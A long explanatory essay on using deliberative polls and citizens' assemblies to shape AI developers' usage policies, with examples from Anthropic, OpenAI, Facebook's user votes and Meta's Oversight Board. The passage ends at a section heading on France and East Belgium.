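# Deliberative polls and citizens' panels for setting the usage rules of general-purpose AI

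## What usage policies and deliberative panels are

General-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, can help with almost any task that involves text, code or images, including harmful tasks. Their developers therefore publish rules on what people may do with them. Developers normally write and revise these rules themselves, but since 2023 several have also tried asking the public. One way to do so is the deliberative panel, in which organisers choose a group of ordinary people by lot, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and record their views at the end. Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* include a forum on chatbots with Meta, an industry-wide forum on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) that DoorDash and Microsoft joined, and a poll in Taiwan on using AI to improve the integrity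 of information.

Panels of this kind take two main forms, the Deliberative Poll and the citizens' assembly. Both began as ways to inform public policy. Applying them to a company's rules requires knowing roughly what those rules look like and who writes them now.

### What a usage policy contains

A usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy, is a developer's published set of rules for what people may do with its models. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in force since 12 November 2026 applies to people who chat with Claude, businesses that build products on it, and those businesses' customers.

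Its longest part lists prohibitions that apply to everyone. Nobody may use Claude to design weapons, write malware, produce sexual material involving children or run networks of fake news outlets. Most of these prohibitions are unsurprising, but others reflect choices that another company could make differently. Anthropic prohibits erotic chat even for adults, for instance, and bans predictive policing as a form of surveillance.

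A second part covers uses that Anthropic allows on conditions, in 11 areas including medical advice, credit, hiring and housing. For example, a landlord may have Claude rank rental applications, but a qualified person with the authority to change the ranking must review it before anyone acts on it. The landlord must also tell applicants that AI was used. Six kinds of physical action by machines connected to Claude, such as steering a vehicle or adjusting a drug dose, have separate requirements, mainly that a qualified person can stop the equipment at any time.

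The remaining guidelines cover particular products. For example, a company that offers its customers a Claude-based chatbot must tell them they are talking to an AI, though it does not have to name Claude.

### Behaviour specifications, safeguards and law

A behaviour specification is a developer's document on how its model should respond, whereas a usage policy sets rules for people. OpenAI's specification is the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. For example, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec has a default against abusive replies, but that the model should generally roast a user who asks for it. Anthropic's new usage clause, by contrast, concerns users' abuse of the model.

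OpenAI divides the Model Spec into hard rules and defaults. Hard rules are mostly prohibitions, covering such things as catastrophic risks and direct physical harm, and neither users nor the developers who build on the model can override them. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else. In one worked example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first making the user justify the venture ethically. This rule limits how much the model moralises, which could matter to users as much as many of the prohibitions do.

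A specification also partly describes how a company wants its models to behave in the future. OpenAI usually writes its specification up to three months ahead of its models' current behavior, and acknowledges that training can lag behind the text or produce behavior inconsistent with it. Changing the document therefore does not by itself change the model.

Technical safeguards are software that detects or blocks certain requests and outputs. They do not exactly match the written rules. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy, and it lets some customers apply for adjusted safeguards through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Prohibited requests can also get past the safeguards.

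A usage policy is not law, although it forbids many things that are also illegal. Anthropic's policy is part of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a contract between the company and the user. The usual penalty for a breach is loss of access. Anthropic (2026) reported in its Transparency Hub that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, a total that may include bans for breaching its other terms or regional restrictions. Users should follow local law where it conflicts with or adds to the policy's requirements for high-risk uses. A company can rewrite its policy at any time, whereas a legislature has to pass laws in public and courts can review how officials apply them. Anthropic also reserves the right to agree to different restrictions with certain government customers.

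### How the rules change: the clause on cruelty

Anthropic revises its usage policy about once a year. The current version is the fifth in a series that began in September 2023, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). One of its additions is a good test case because it concerns a question on which people disagree deeply and few have a settled view.

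In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end a conversation in rare, extreme cases of abuse. On 8 October 2026 it published a policy under which users may not "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The clause took effect on 12 November. Before then, CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quoted the company as limiting the ban to extreme cases of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose", and as exempting ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and model testing. These limits do not appear beside the clause in the policy.

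AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) that Claude's ability to end the conversation remains the main enforcement mechanism. The general sanctions also apply. Rijo compared the policy before and after the revision and found that Anthropic used to act when it learned of a violation and may now act when it suspects one.

Anthropic decided on the cruelty clause and has not publicly attributed it to any named person or committee. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company explained that it revises the policy each year in response to its models' capabilities and customer feedback. Its *Usage Policy update* (2025) listed user feedback, product changes, regulation and enforcement priorities as reasons for that year's changes. Neither list includes the wider public, and neither the policy nor AFP's report mentions a panel,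 a survey or a comment period on the clause. People outside the company may still have given opinions, but there is no sign that the public had a say. Through its *Trust & Compliance Center*, Anthropic offers to email customers when the policy changes.

Anthropic consults outsiders on related matters. Its *Election safeguards update* names three organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project, that are working with it on a review of how its models handle free expression. These are experts and advocates, and the review covers the models' behaviour, not the usage policy. OpenAI's procedure for changing the Model Spec is formally more open. Any employee can propose a change, and OpenAI credits many past changes to public feedback, including some deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. Staff from many departments approve the final text, so the decision still stays inside the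 company.

The cruelty clause shows why somebody might want a different procedure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the *New York Times* in February 2026 that the company does not know whether its models are conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote in September that they are not and that giving them moral protection is "a recipe for disaster". The *Express Tribune* also reported the view of an AI services manager who thought the consciousness question was a trap but supported the rule because AI systems reflect what people put into them. More engineering will not settle which of these views should govern millions of users. OpenAI acknowledges that models often operate where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree".

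Other changes in the same revision affect people who may never have used Claude. Rijo noted that Anthropic dropped its blanket ban on personalised vote and campaign targeting. Political campaigns are potential customers and can tell Anthropic what they think of such a rule, but most of the voters they target have no similar way to do so.

### Fishkin's case for considered opinion

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued for decades that ordinary opinion polls are a poor way to find out what the public thinks. He builds on the economist Anthony Downs, who pointed out in 1957 that a single vote hardly ever changes an outcome. A citizen who spends several evenings studying a policy question gets almost nothing in return, so it is rational to stay uninformed. A pollster who calls an uninformed citizen will still get an answer, and will count it the same as one from someone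 who has thought about the question for years. A developer who polled a good sample would therefore get an accurate measurement of opinions that many people have barely formed, or have formed after hearing only one side.

An open consultation has a different weakness. Respondents have usually thought about the subject, but people who care enough to respond seldom resemble the rest of the public. A comment period on the cruelty clause would probably have drawn people convinced that models can suffer and people alarmed by that idea, but few of the many who had never considered the question.

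Fishkin's remedy is to keep the poll's random sample and add the deliberation that the poll leaves out. The aim is to find people's considered preferences, meaning what they want after hearing information, opposing arguments and each other's views. If the sample resembles the population and the conditions for discussion are good, the panel's final opinions indicate what the whole population would think if everyone could deliberate in the same way. If the sample were skewed or the briefing slanted, the findings would apply only to the people in the room.

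There is good evidence that deliberation changes people's answers. In a national Deliberative Poll on climate and energy in the United States in 2021, 962 people answered 72 policy questions before and after deliberating, and their answers changed significantly on 66 of them. Almost all the changes were toward doing more about climate change, across party lines, although Democrats also became more favourable to new nuclear plants and most Republicans stayed wary of a fixed date for ending oil and gas. It is harder to show that the later opinions were better. Fishkin would point to the balanced materials and the expert panels with competing views. A sceptic could answer that a subtly one-sided briefing would also produce such uniform movement, and the before-and-after figures alone are not enough to settle the question.

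The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has raised a deeper objection. The more the panel members change their minds, the less they agree with the people they are supposed to represent, who have not deliberated and may not even know that the panel exists. She asks why those people should accept the result. Fishkin replies partly that the panel shows what they would probably think under better conditions, and partly that organisers should publish the panel's reasons so that others can weigh them. This reply is more convincing when the panel gives advice than when a company uses the result to bind people who never heard the arguments.

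### How the two kinds of panel work

In a Deliberative Poll, organisers draw a random sample and survey it before participants see any materials. Participants then receive a briefing that sets out arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in groups of about ten, with a moderator who keeps the conversation fair, and each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who hold different views. After several rounds of discussion and questions, participants answer the original survey again, individually. Nobody asks them to reach agreement. Organisers often give the same survey to a control group that does not deliberate, which had 661 members in the 2021 climate poll.

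A citizens' assembly is smaller, meets for longer, and writes its own conclusions. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* defines it as a group chosen by lottery and broadly representative of a community, whose members learn and deliberate together to form collective recommendations. Organisers typically send out many invitations and draw members from those who accept, using quotas so that the group matches the population in age, sex and other traits. Members hear from experts and interested parties, discuss what they have heard with the help of facilitators, draft recommendations and vote on them, then give a report to whoever convened them. DemocracyNext counts more than 600 uses of the model, on subjects from urban planning to abortion. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which began in 2019, is a large example.

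| | Deliberative Poll | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Usually a few hundred people; 962 in the 2021 climate poll | Usually between 50 and 150; 150 in the French convention |
| Length | Usually a weekend, or a few online sessions | Several weekends over some months; seven in the French case |
| Source of the proposals | The organisers, beforehand | Largely the members |
| Final step | Each person answers a survey alone | The members vote on a joint text |
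| Product | Percentages for each question, before and after | Written recommendations; 149 in the French case |

A Deliberative Poll measures opinion more precisely than an assembly because it has more participants. A simple random sample of 962 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 8 for a sample of 150. Real panels are somewhat less accurate because many of the people invited decline. A Deliberative Poll therefore suits a developer that already has two or three versions of a clause and wants to know how much support each has after deliberation. An assembly is better when the developer does not yet know what the clause should be, because its members can propose a rule that nobody at the company had thought of.

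### What these panels are not

People often confuse deliberative panels with cheaper ways of hearing from the public, such as opinion surveys. A survey may use an equally good sample, and a Deliberative Poll begins with a survey, but a survey alone records only people's first answers. It is the right tool for finding out what people think today, for instance whether a new rule would surprise them.

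Polis and similar online tools fall somewhere in between. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on statements from others. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements with support across the groups. This can reveal unexpected common ground among thousands of people at low cost. However, participation is often open to anyone, so a motivated few can again be overrepresented. An organiser can fix that by inviting a representative sample, as Anthropic did in a 2023 project, but participants still vote without being briefed or responding to one another's reasons.

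Developers mention user feedback more than any other source. Anthropic invites users to report bad outputs with a thumbs-down button, and OpenAI collects comments through forms. These reports help developers find rules that work badly in practice. But they come from people who use the product and had a reason to write in, so they will rarely come from someone like a rental applicant whom a landlord's software ranked last.

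A panel can avoid all these weaknesses and still mislead, so a reader who sees a headline about one needs to know whom it represents, what it was asked, and what its answer changes. For the cruelty clause, a panel of American adults could not represent Claude's users in other countries. Its members might readily agree that cruelty toward an AI is distasteful but object to a company closing accounts over it, so the result would depend heavily on which of the two questions the organisers asked. And if Anthropic had not committed in advance to acting on the answer, it could have published the same clause whatever the panel concluded.

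## Choosing which rules to put to a panel

Anthropic's usage policy lists nearly 90 prohibited uses under 15 headings, plus conditions for high-risk uses. No panel could consider them all, so a developer has to pick a few clauses. For comparison, participants in an October 2024 forum on AI agents, held by Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, worked through 19 proposals, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab.

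A good way to choose rules for a panel is to ask what would settle a disagreement about each one. Existing law settles some disagreements. Others are mostly technical and depend on what a model can do and what an attacker could do with it. The rules suited to a panel are the remaining ones, where people could agree on all the facts and still disagree because they care about different things.

### What settles each clause

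Rules that repeat the law are the easiest to leave off a panel's agenda. For example, Anthropic prohibits using Claude to traffic people or sell illegal drugs. If a panel voted to delete that rule, the conduct would still be a crime, and the company might become liable for helping.

These clauses are not always easy to identify, because laws differ between countries. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit real-time biometric identification in public places and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. The EU's AI Act restricts both practices, so a panel could not loosen these rules for Europe. Elsewhere the rules may go further than local law, and a panel could reasonably ask whether they should. OpenAI also bans real-money gambling for everyone, although it is legal in many countries and Anthropic has no such clause.

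OpenAI requires its own approval for national security and law enforcement work. Yet in its principles for national security partnerships, it argues that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI. A panel convened by a company is not such an institution, so rules on government use belong mainly with legislatures. The company still needs some rule until a legislature acts.

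Clauses on weapons and cyberattacks depend mostly on technical risk. Anthropic prohibits modifying a biological agent to make it spread more easily, and almost nobody would vote to allow that. The harder questions are whether a particular model gives an attacker help that a search engine would not, and how often a filter misses a dangerous request. Experts answer these questions by testing the model, and discussion among several hundred members of the public would not improve the answers. But a value question usually remains after the tests. A filter that stops people from attacking computer networks will sometimes block legitimate security researchers, and somebody has to decide how much of that to accept.

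The best candidates for a panel are clauses on which well-informed people still disagree. For example, Anthropic prohibits content that trivialises graphic violence, which could cover much dark comedy. OpenAI prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but its policy does not settle whether selling an AI companion to a lonely person counts. OpenAI also requires human review before an agent takes high-stakes actions in areas such as housing and insurance, but this leaves open how much an agent may do unasked in everyday matters, such as replying to a friend's message.

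Some rules that look technical contain value judgements. Where the law permits, Anthropic lets an insurer pay a claim on Claude's recommendation without human review, but not refuse one. This rule treats a wrongful refusal as worse than a wrongful payment. Many people would probably agree, although the insurer's other customers cover wrongful payments through their premiums.

### What a panel has time to do

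Whether a question suits a panel depends on how quickly it must be answered as well as on its subject. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to working out what a society values and how much risk it will bear to get it. Their slowness helps with that work but is a serious handicap in diagnosing a technical incident, which needs specialists quickly and may involve information that is dangerous to spread. For emergencies, Xiyue suggests that an assembly set limits beforehand on what officials may do. It could also review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

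Suppose someone finds a way to make a model help with nerve agents. Staff would have to tighten the filters that night, which leaves no time for a panel to contribute usefully. But an earlier panel could have decided how many legitimate chemists the company may lock out in such a case, and how soon someone must review the decision. A later panel could check whether the company kept to those limits.

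Xiyue's essay argues for its division of labour without testing it, and it concerns public officials more than companies. Developers may also find that division too convenient, since a company could give its panel the questions about jokes and romance and keep all the dangerous ones for itself. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, complains that powerful individuals make nearly all the key decisions about AI behind closed doors, and her team held a US public assembly specifically on high-risk AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang go further and propose an assembly independent of both companies and governments. A developer can partly address these concerns by giving a panel the value question in a risky clause instead of keeping the whole clause off the agenda.

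### A worked example: political campaigning

OpenAI's policy bans "political campaigning", lobbying and election interference. Read literally, the ban on campaigning would stop a candidate from using ChatGPT to plan the catering for a rally. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page, gives a narrower definition. Campaigns may use the company's models for internal memos, data analysis and speeches that a person will deliver. They may not use the models to produce campaign messages at scale, decide which voters receive which message, or run chatbots that talk to the public. The restrictions apply to all users, not only official campaigns. OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

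Anthropic has handled the same subject differently. Its June 2024 policy banned advocacy for any candidate, party or political position. In 2025, after users complained, Anthropic narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. In November 2026 it also dropped the blanket ban on targeting, as Rijo reported. Two companies with similar products, and presumably similar evidence, have ended up with different rules, which suggests that the disagreement is largely about values and that a panel could help.

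However, a panel could not give a useful answer to the question "Should OpenAI allow political campaigning?" The phrase covers several activities, and a reasonable person might want to allow some of them and ban others. Organisers could offer these four proposals instead:

| Proposal | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign may use the model to write emails, texts and posts for large numbers of voters. | A candidate for a town council could produce as much material as a rich opponent. | Voters could receive more campaign material than journalists or regulators can check. |
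| A campaign may use the model to decide which voters get which message. | Voters would hear more about issues that concern them, and campaigns already do this with other software. | A candidate could make promises to one group that other groups never see. |
| A campaign may run a chatbot for voters, provided that it identifies itself as AI. | A voter could ask about a detail of a tax plan that no leaflet covers. | The chatbot could misstate the plan, or press a voter in private where opponents cannot reply. |
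| Any limits apply to official campaigns and paid advocates, but not to private individuals. | Arguing for a cause is ordinary free speech. | Campaigns could evade the limits by working through their supporters. |

Panel members would vote on each proposal separately. They might accept mass emails and chatbots but reject targeting, and a single vote on campaigning would hide that difference. The proposal on private individuals matters only if the panel rejects at least one of the others. All four are specific enough for the company's staff to turn a result into policy text.

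The facts in the briefing need as much care as the proposals. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in a sample of 250,000 Claude conversations from one week, about 0.002%, or about five conversations at most, broke the company's election rules. That percentage makes misuse sound negligible, even though a single conversation could produce text for thousands of voters. The week was also well before the vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) later reported that elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of US conversations in that sample and more than 5% on Election Day. A panel on OpenAI's clause would need comparable figures from OpenAI.

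### How defaults and missing options change the result

A panel's result can depend on which rule stays in place by default. OpenAI currently bans using its models to target voters, so its panel would naturally consider whether to lift the ban, while Anthropic's would consider whether to bring one back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of each panel firmly want to allow targeting, 35% firmly want to ban it, and the other 25% are unsure and vote to keep the existing rule. The two panels would then endorse opposite rules despite holding the same opinions, with OpenAI's keeping the ban by 60 to 40 and Anthropic's keeping the permission by 65 to 35.

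Requiring a large majority for change makes this worse. Under a two-thirds threshold, OpenAI's ban would survive even if 60% of the panel wanted to lift it. Organisers can reduce the problem by presenting both rules as equal options without saying which is in force, and by reporting how many people were unsure.

Leaving out an option can be just as misleading. In the 2024 Meta forum, participants considered whether an agent should remember a user's past behaviour. They preferred proposals that let users actively choose over those that made memory the default or asked for permission only once. The organisers could not have found this preference if they had offered only memory by default or no memory at all. Participants were also more willing to accept an agent's help with a user's real-life relationships if the other person knew about it.

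The table of campaign proposals has a gap of this kind. Organisers could add an option that allows targeting if the campaign publishes every version of its messages. Without that option, someone who objects mainly to secrecy would probably vote against targeting, and the company might report the vote as opposition to targeting itself. Even when the options are complete, their wording can affect the answers. Participants in Meta's 2023 chatbot forum gave contradictory answers to differently worded proposals.

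### Who sets the agenda when the company pays

Whoever drafts the proposals can influence the outcome without interfering in the discussion or the vote. When a developer pays for a panel, the developer's staff start with much of this power. They know which clauses the company might change, hold the usage data, and can decline to fund a panel on an awkward subject.

This influence does not require bad faith. One of the two themes of the 2024 forum was how agents should provide proactive and personalised experiences. The theme presupposed that agents would provide them, even if individual proposals could limit how. That is a sensible question for a company building such agents, but a privacy campaigner might have begun by asking whether Meta should hold the necessary data at all.

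A company can also fill the agenda with proposals that hardly anyone would oppose. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes randomly selected assemblies to decide on uses of personal data, notes that deliberative panels typically reach high rates of agreement. That agreement is impressive if the members faced a hard choice, but means little if they merely agreed that AI should be transparent. Each proposal should therefore be presented with its drawbacks, as in the 2024 forum, where participants received a list of benefits and drawbacks.

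Developers have good reason to keep some clauses away from any panel. OpenAI prohibits using its models' outputs to train competing models, which mainly protects its business, although it also gives a safety reason. It also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing". The public has a clear interest in that rule because it affects whether outsiders can check the company's safety claims, but a developer seems unlikely to volunteer it for discussion.

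The usual safeguard is an outside advisory committee that checks the proposals and the briefing for accuracy and balance. For the campaigning clause, it might include a campaign manager, an election official, a privacy advocate and a researcher who studies persuasion. The committee needs the power to reject a proposal or require that one be included. If it can only comment, the company benefits from the members' reputations while keeping control of the agenda. The company should also disclose what it pays the members.

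Publishing the briefing lets everyone else check it too. This is most useful before the panel meets, when the organisers can still add any argument that a critic finds missing. Publishing it later still helps readers decide how far to trust the result.

Finally, the panel should be able to add proposals. This is easy in a citizens' assembly but harder in a Deliberative Poll, where the survey has to stay the same throughout. Organisers can let a small pilot group suggest proposals before they finalise the survey. They can also put new proposals to a vote at the end, though they will have no earlier results to compare the vote with.

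In the campaigning example, members might notice that all four proposals concern what campaigns do with the model, and none covers how it should respond to a voter who asks for advice. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and ballot measures than in better-known contests. How the model responds to voters is strictly a matter for the behaviour specification, but a panel worried about elections might care about it more than about campaign emails.

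### Whether ordinary people can judge risky uses

Many people would object, with some reason, that a lay panel is not competent to judge dangerous uses of AI and cannot see the confidential information it would need.

In the 2024 forum, about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey deliberated, and about 1,000 others answered the same surveys without deliberating. Participants understood some facts about AI better afterwards, but CDDRL reports that more technical points remained challenging, including hallucination, in which a model generates false or nonsensical statements. This is a problem for some clauses. For example, a person who does not grasp that a model can be fluent and wrong will probably underestimate the danger of letting it give medical advice without a doctor's review. Organisers could make this easier to apply by saying how many answers in a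 hundred contain a serious mistake.

A smaller panel in the United States spent longer on its subject. Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked 40 randomly selected residents how their local government should use AI. Over three weekends they considered bias, accuracy, the environmental footprint of data centres and possible improvements to county services. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, though the count alone doesn't show whether they chose well.

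Both panels considered fairly ordinary uses of AI. Neither had to estimate the chance that a model would help someone make a pathogen, and there is little reason to think that either would have done it well. More time would help a little, but the largest assemblies that *From Clicks to Consensus* describes, with about 100 members, deliberate for about 20 days, which is too short to gain a virologist's expertise.

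The best reply is that a panel does not have to estimate the risks. Experts can do that, and the panel can decide which trade-off to accept. Suppose that a developer has to choose between three settings for a filter on cybersecurity requests, and that outside testers give these invented estimates:

| Filter setting | Malicious requests that get through, per 1,000 | Legitimate requests that the filter refuses, per 1,000 |
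|---|---|---|
| Loose | 50 | 2 |
| Medium | 20 | 10 |
| Strict | 5 | 60 |

Moving from medium to strict would stop another 15 of every 1,000 malicious requests but would also refuse another 50 of every 1,000 legitimate ones. No further test can show whether that is worth it. A panel could discuss it after hearing from a hospital that lost its records to hackers and from a security firm slowed down by strict filters. The panel would also need to know the total number of each kind of request, since legitimate ones may be far more common. Juries also reach verdicts after hearing expert witnesses.

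This division of labour also removes much of the need for secrecy. The panel needs the testers' numbers, but it doesn't need to know which requests got through or how the filter works, details that could help attackers. Someone trustworthy still has to see those details and vouch for the numbers. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its systems, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge within hours. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators cannot reassure a company's rivals if the company itself engages them and defines the risk thresholds they use. A panel would have the same reason to doubt them. It could rely on the numbers more safely if the advisory committee chose the evaluators, and the panel itself could help set the thresholds.

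The reply works less well for rare catastrophes. If experts' estimates of the chance that a model enables a biological attack differ by a factor of a hundred, the panel's choice will depend mostly on which expert it believes. The potential victims would also include people in countries the panel does not represent. A developer should probably leave its core bans on such weapons to specialists and the law. It could still ask a panel about related rules, such as which researchers may use a model with fewer restrictions and what they must prove first.

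## Deciding in advance whether the result binds or advises

Suppose 58% of a panel votes to keep OpenAI's ban on using its models to target voters. What happens next depends on the panel's mandate, which is the developer's statement, made before the panel meets, of what it will do with the result. The statement has to come first because a company that already knows the result can take it more or less seriously depending on whether it likes the result. People asked to give up a weekend or more should also know what their time might change.

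### Five mandates, from weakest to strongest

| Mandate | Who could enforce it | Main cost to the developer | Easiest way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Nobody outside the company | The panel's fees and some staff time | Ignore the advice |
| Published advice | Journalists, users and panel members, by criticising the company | Embarrassment if it does something else | Publish late, or publish only a summary |
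| Respond-or-explain duty | The same people, and possibly a consumer regulator | Staff must give reasons that outsiders can check | Give vague reasons |
| Adoption unless the board overrides | Directors, and shareholders if the rule is in the company's governing documents | Directors must vote openly against the panel | Override, or repeal the rule |
| Binding adoption | A court or regulator, if someone has the right to bring a case | The company gives up control of the clause | Interpret the result narrowly, or invoke a legal exception |

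Private advice, like ordinary market research, can help a company test draft rules. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed it, and the company may publicise only the finding that flatters it. Publishing the advice prevents this if the organisers, rather than the company, control the release of the full results.

A respond-or-explain duty is a commitment to adopt each recommendation or publish reasons for refusing it. It needs a deadline and a short list of permitted answers, such as "adopt", "adopt in part" and "refuse". Otherwise the company can reply that it welcomes the recommendation and will take it into account, which commits it to nothing. A respond-or-explain commitment may have some legal force even without a contract. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and in 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises.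 It is unclear whether the commission would treat a broken promise to a panel the same way.

Under the fourth mandate, a recommendation takes effect unless a stated majority of directors votes against it. If the threshold is three quarters, six members of an eight-person board would have to oppose the panel. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, the threshold also has to be in the company's certificate of incorporation or bylaws, because otherwise a simple majority of the directors at a meeting can act for the board. If the company announced its three-quarters rule only in a blog post, five of the eight directors could drop it at their next meeting. A shareholder who controls the company could also replace the directors.

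A binding mandate can rest on a contract, a charter or a statute. A contract needs another party that can sue, such as a trust set up for the purpose, and it lasts only for its term. A provision in the company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) is more durable because changing it normally takes a shareholder vote as well as the board's approval. A statute is the only one of the three that the company cannot repeal, although the company could lobby against it or withdraw its product from the country. *Deliberation in legal texts* (Smith, Redman and Thorburn, 2026) collects examples of laws that establish deliberative processes, including the clauses that give them binding force, which could save a legislature some drafting.

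### Facebook's user votes

Facebook once promised its users a binding vote on its rules. In February 2009 it changed its terms of service in a way that many users took as a claim to own their data, then reversed the change after an outcry. Later that month Facebook (2009) announced that users could comment and vote on replacement documents. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active registered users voted. The company would still decide the timing and rollout of products. As *Facebook Adopting New Usage Policies* pointed out, users therefore had no vote on that year's unpopular redesign of the home page.

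The new documents extended the system to later changes. A proposal that drew more than 7,000 comments would go to a vote, with the same 30% threshold. Facebook held three votes in all:

| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 600,000 | About 60 million | 74.4% for the new documents | Adopted the new documents |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 270 million | About 87% for the existing documents | Adopted the new documents |
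| December 2012 | 668,872 | More than 300 million | About 88% for the existing documents | Adopted the new documents |

Turnout was about 0.3% in the first vote and below 0.1% in the other two. *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (Los Angeles Times, 2009) attributed the low turnout in the first vote partly to its subject, since the old and new documents overlapped so much that it took about an hour to work out the differences. Facebook still said it would disregard the threshold for that vote and treat the result as valid. Eddy (2009), in *Facebook Releases Results of Governance Vote*, quoted the company's general counsel as saying it would consider lowering the threshold.

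It did not do so, and by June 2012 Facebook had grown from 200 million users to more than 900 million, which more than quadrupled the number of votes needed. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) announced that the company would review the system, partly because regulators now held it to account in ways they had not in 2009. Facebook then treated the June result as advisory and adopted the changes that most voters had opposed (Benton Institute, *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*).

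The December proposals included abolishing the votes. Facebook adopted the package even though users opposed it by more than seven to one, with 589,141 votes for the existing documents. Schrage (2012) announced the result in *Our Site Governance Vote* and credited the comment period with several clarifications, including one on how Facebook shares information with its affiliates. The written comments therefore changed the final text slightly.

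Facebook kept to its published rules in 2012. It also had a reasonable argument against following the voters, who had chosen to take part and may not have resembled other users. But the turnout threshold was so high that the company could do as it wished after every vote. The same threshold would be even less realistic for a large AI company. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, so a binding vote would need more than 300 million participants, nearly twice the number who voted in the 2024 US presidential election.

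A panel chosen by lot does not need a mass turnout, but a developer could create a similar obstacle by requiring near-unanimity or an unrealistic response rate from the people it invites. Any such condition should be one that an ordinary, well-run panel would meet.

Facebook also wrote the options for its 2009 vote. In openDemocracy's *E Pluribus Facebook*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain compared the vote to asking children whether they want red or green pyjamas without letting them discuss bedtime. He still voted, and he thought Facebook had gone further than most companies would consider going.

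### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2018, Facebook, now called Meta, announced the Oversight Board to review its decisions about whether particular posts should stay up. The members are experts in fields such as free expression and technology, not randomly selected members of the public. But the board's mandate is much more detailed than that of the earlier user votes, and it shows how a company can bind itself on some matters while keeping control of others.

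A single institution can make binding decisions on individual cases and advise on policy. Facebook's *Oversight Board Charter* (2019) makes the board's decision on each case binding unless carrying it out could violate the law. If identical posts appear in a similar context, the company only has to consider whether it is feasible to treat them the same way. The board's guidance on the rules is advisory, but the company must respond to its recommendations within 60 days.

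The board's advice can have wider effects than a binding decision on one post. Meta used to remove posts that put the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", near the name of a person it considered dangerous. The rule treated the word as praise in every case, and the word led to more removals than any other single word. In 2024 the Oversight Board recommended ending automatic removal, and Meta accepted most of its recommendations. The board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that the number of widely viewed posts containing the word then rose by 19.5%.

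How often Meta follows the advice is less clear. According to the board's five-year report, Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The board's homepage (Oversight Board, 2024) gives 60% of more than 250, and the 60% includes recommendations still in progress. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by the end of 2025, but an answer can be a refusal. None of these figures separates recommendations Meta disliked from ones it would have adopted anyway.

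Several features protect the board from retaliation. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust and cannot take back money it has already committed. Members serve three-year terms, and the trustees cannot remove them for their content decisions. Amending the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board.

Meta still appoints the trustees and decides how much to give next. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* lists $130 million at the launch, $150 million in 2022 and at least $30 million a year under a 2024 commitment. The latest extension adds $13 million, a figure MediaPost attributes to Reuters. The board clearly depends on renewals, though these sums cover different periods and so do not prove that Meta has cut its funding. The board also cannot veto policy, so when Meta overhauled its fact-checking in 2025,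 it could only criticise the change.

In *The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight*, Chu (2026) credits the board with making Meta more transparent and influencing its policies, but criticises its limited independence and narrow jurisdiction. Chu prefers the dispute settlement bodies under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulators must certify. The act gives users a legal right to bring disputes to these bodies, but the bodies cannot impose a binding settlement, so a process can have legal backing without producing binding decisions.

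People from the Oversight Board have urged AI companies to copy parts of its model. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* recommends irrevocable funding, fixed terms and a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response to both. Nossel, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, objects that Anthropic's constitution for Claude is "about vibes, not rights". Nossel is a member of the board, which hopes to work with other companies, so these are partly arguments for its own services. The board says no other social media platform has set up anything similar.

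### Promises by governments in France and East Belgium

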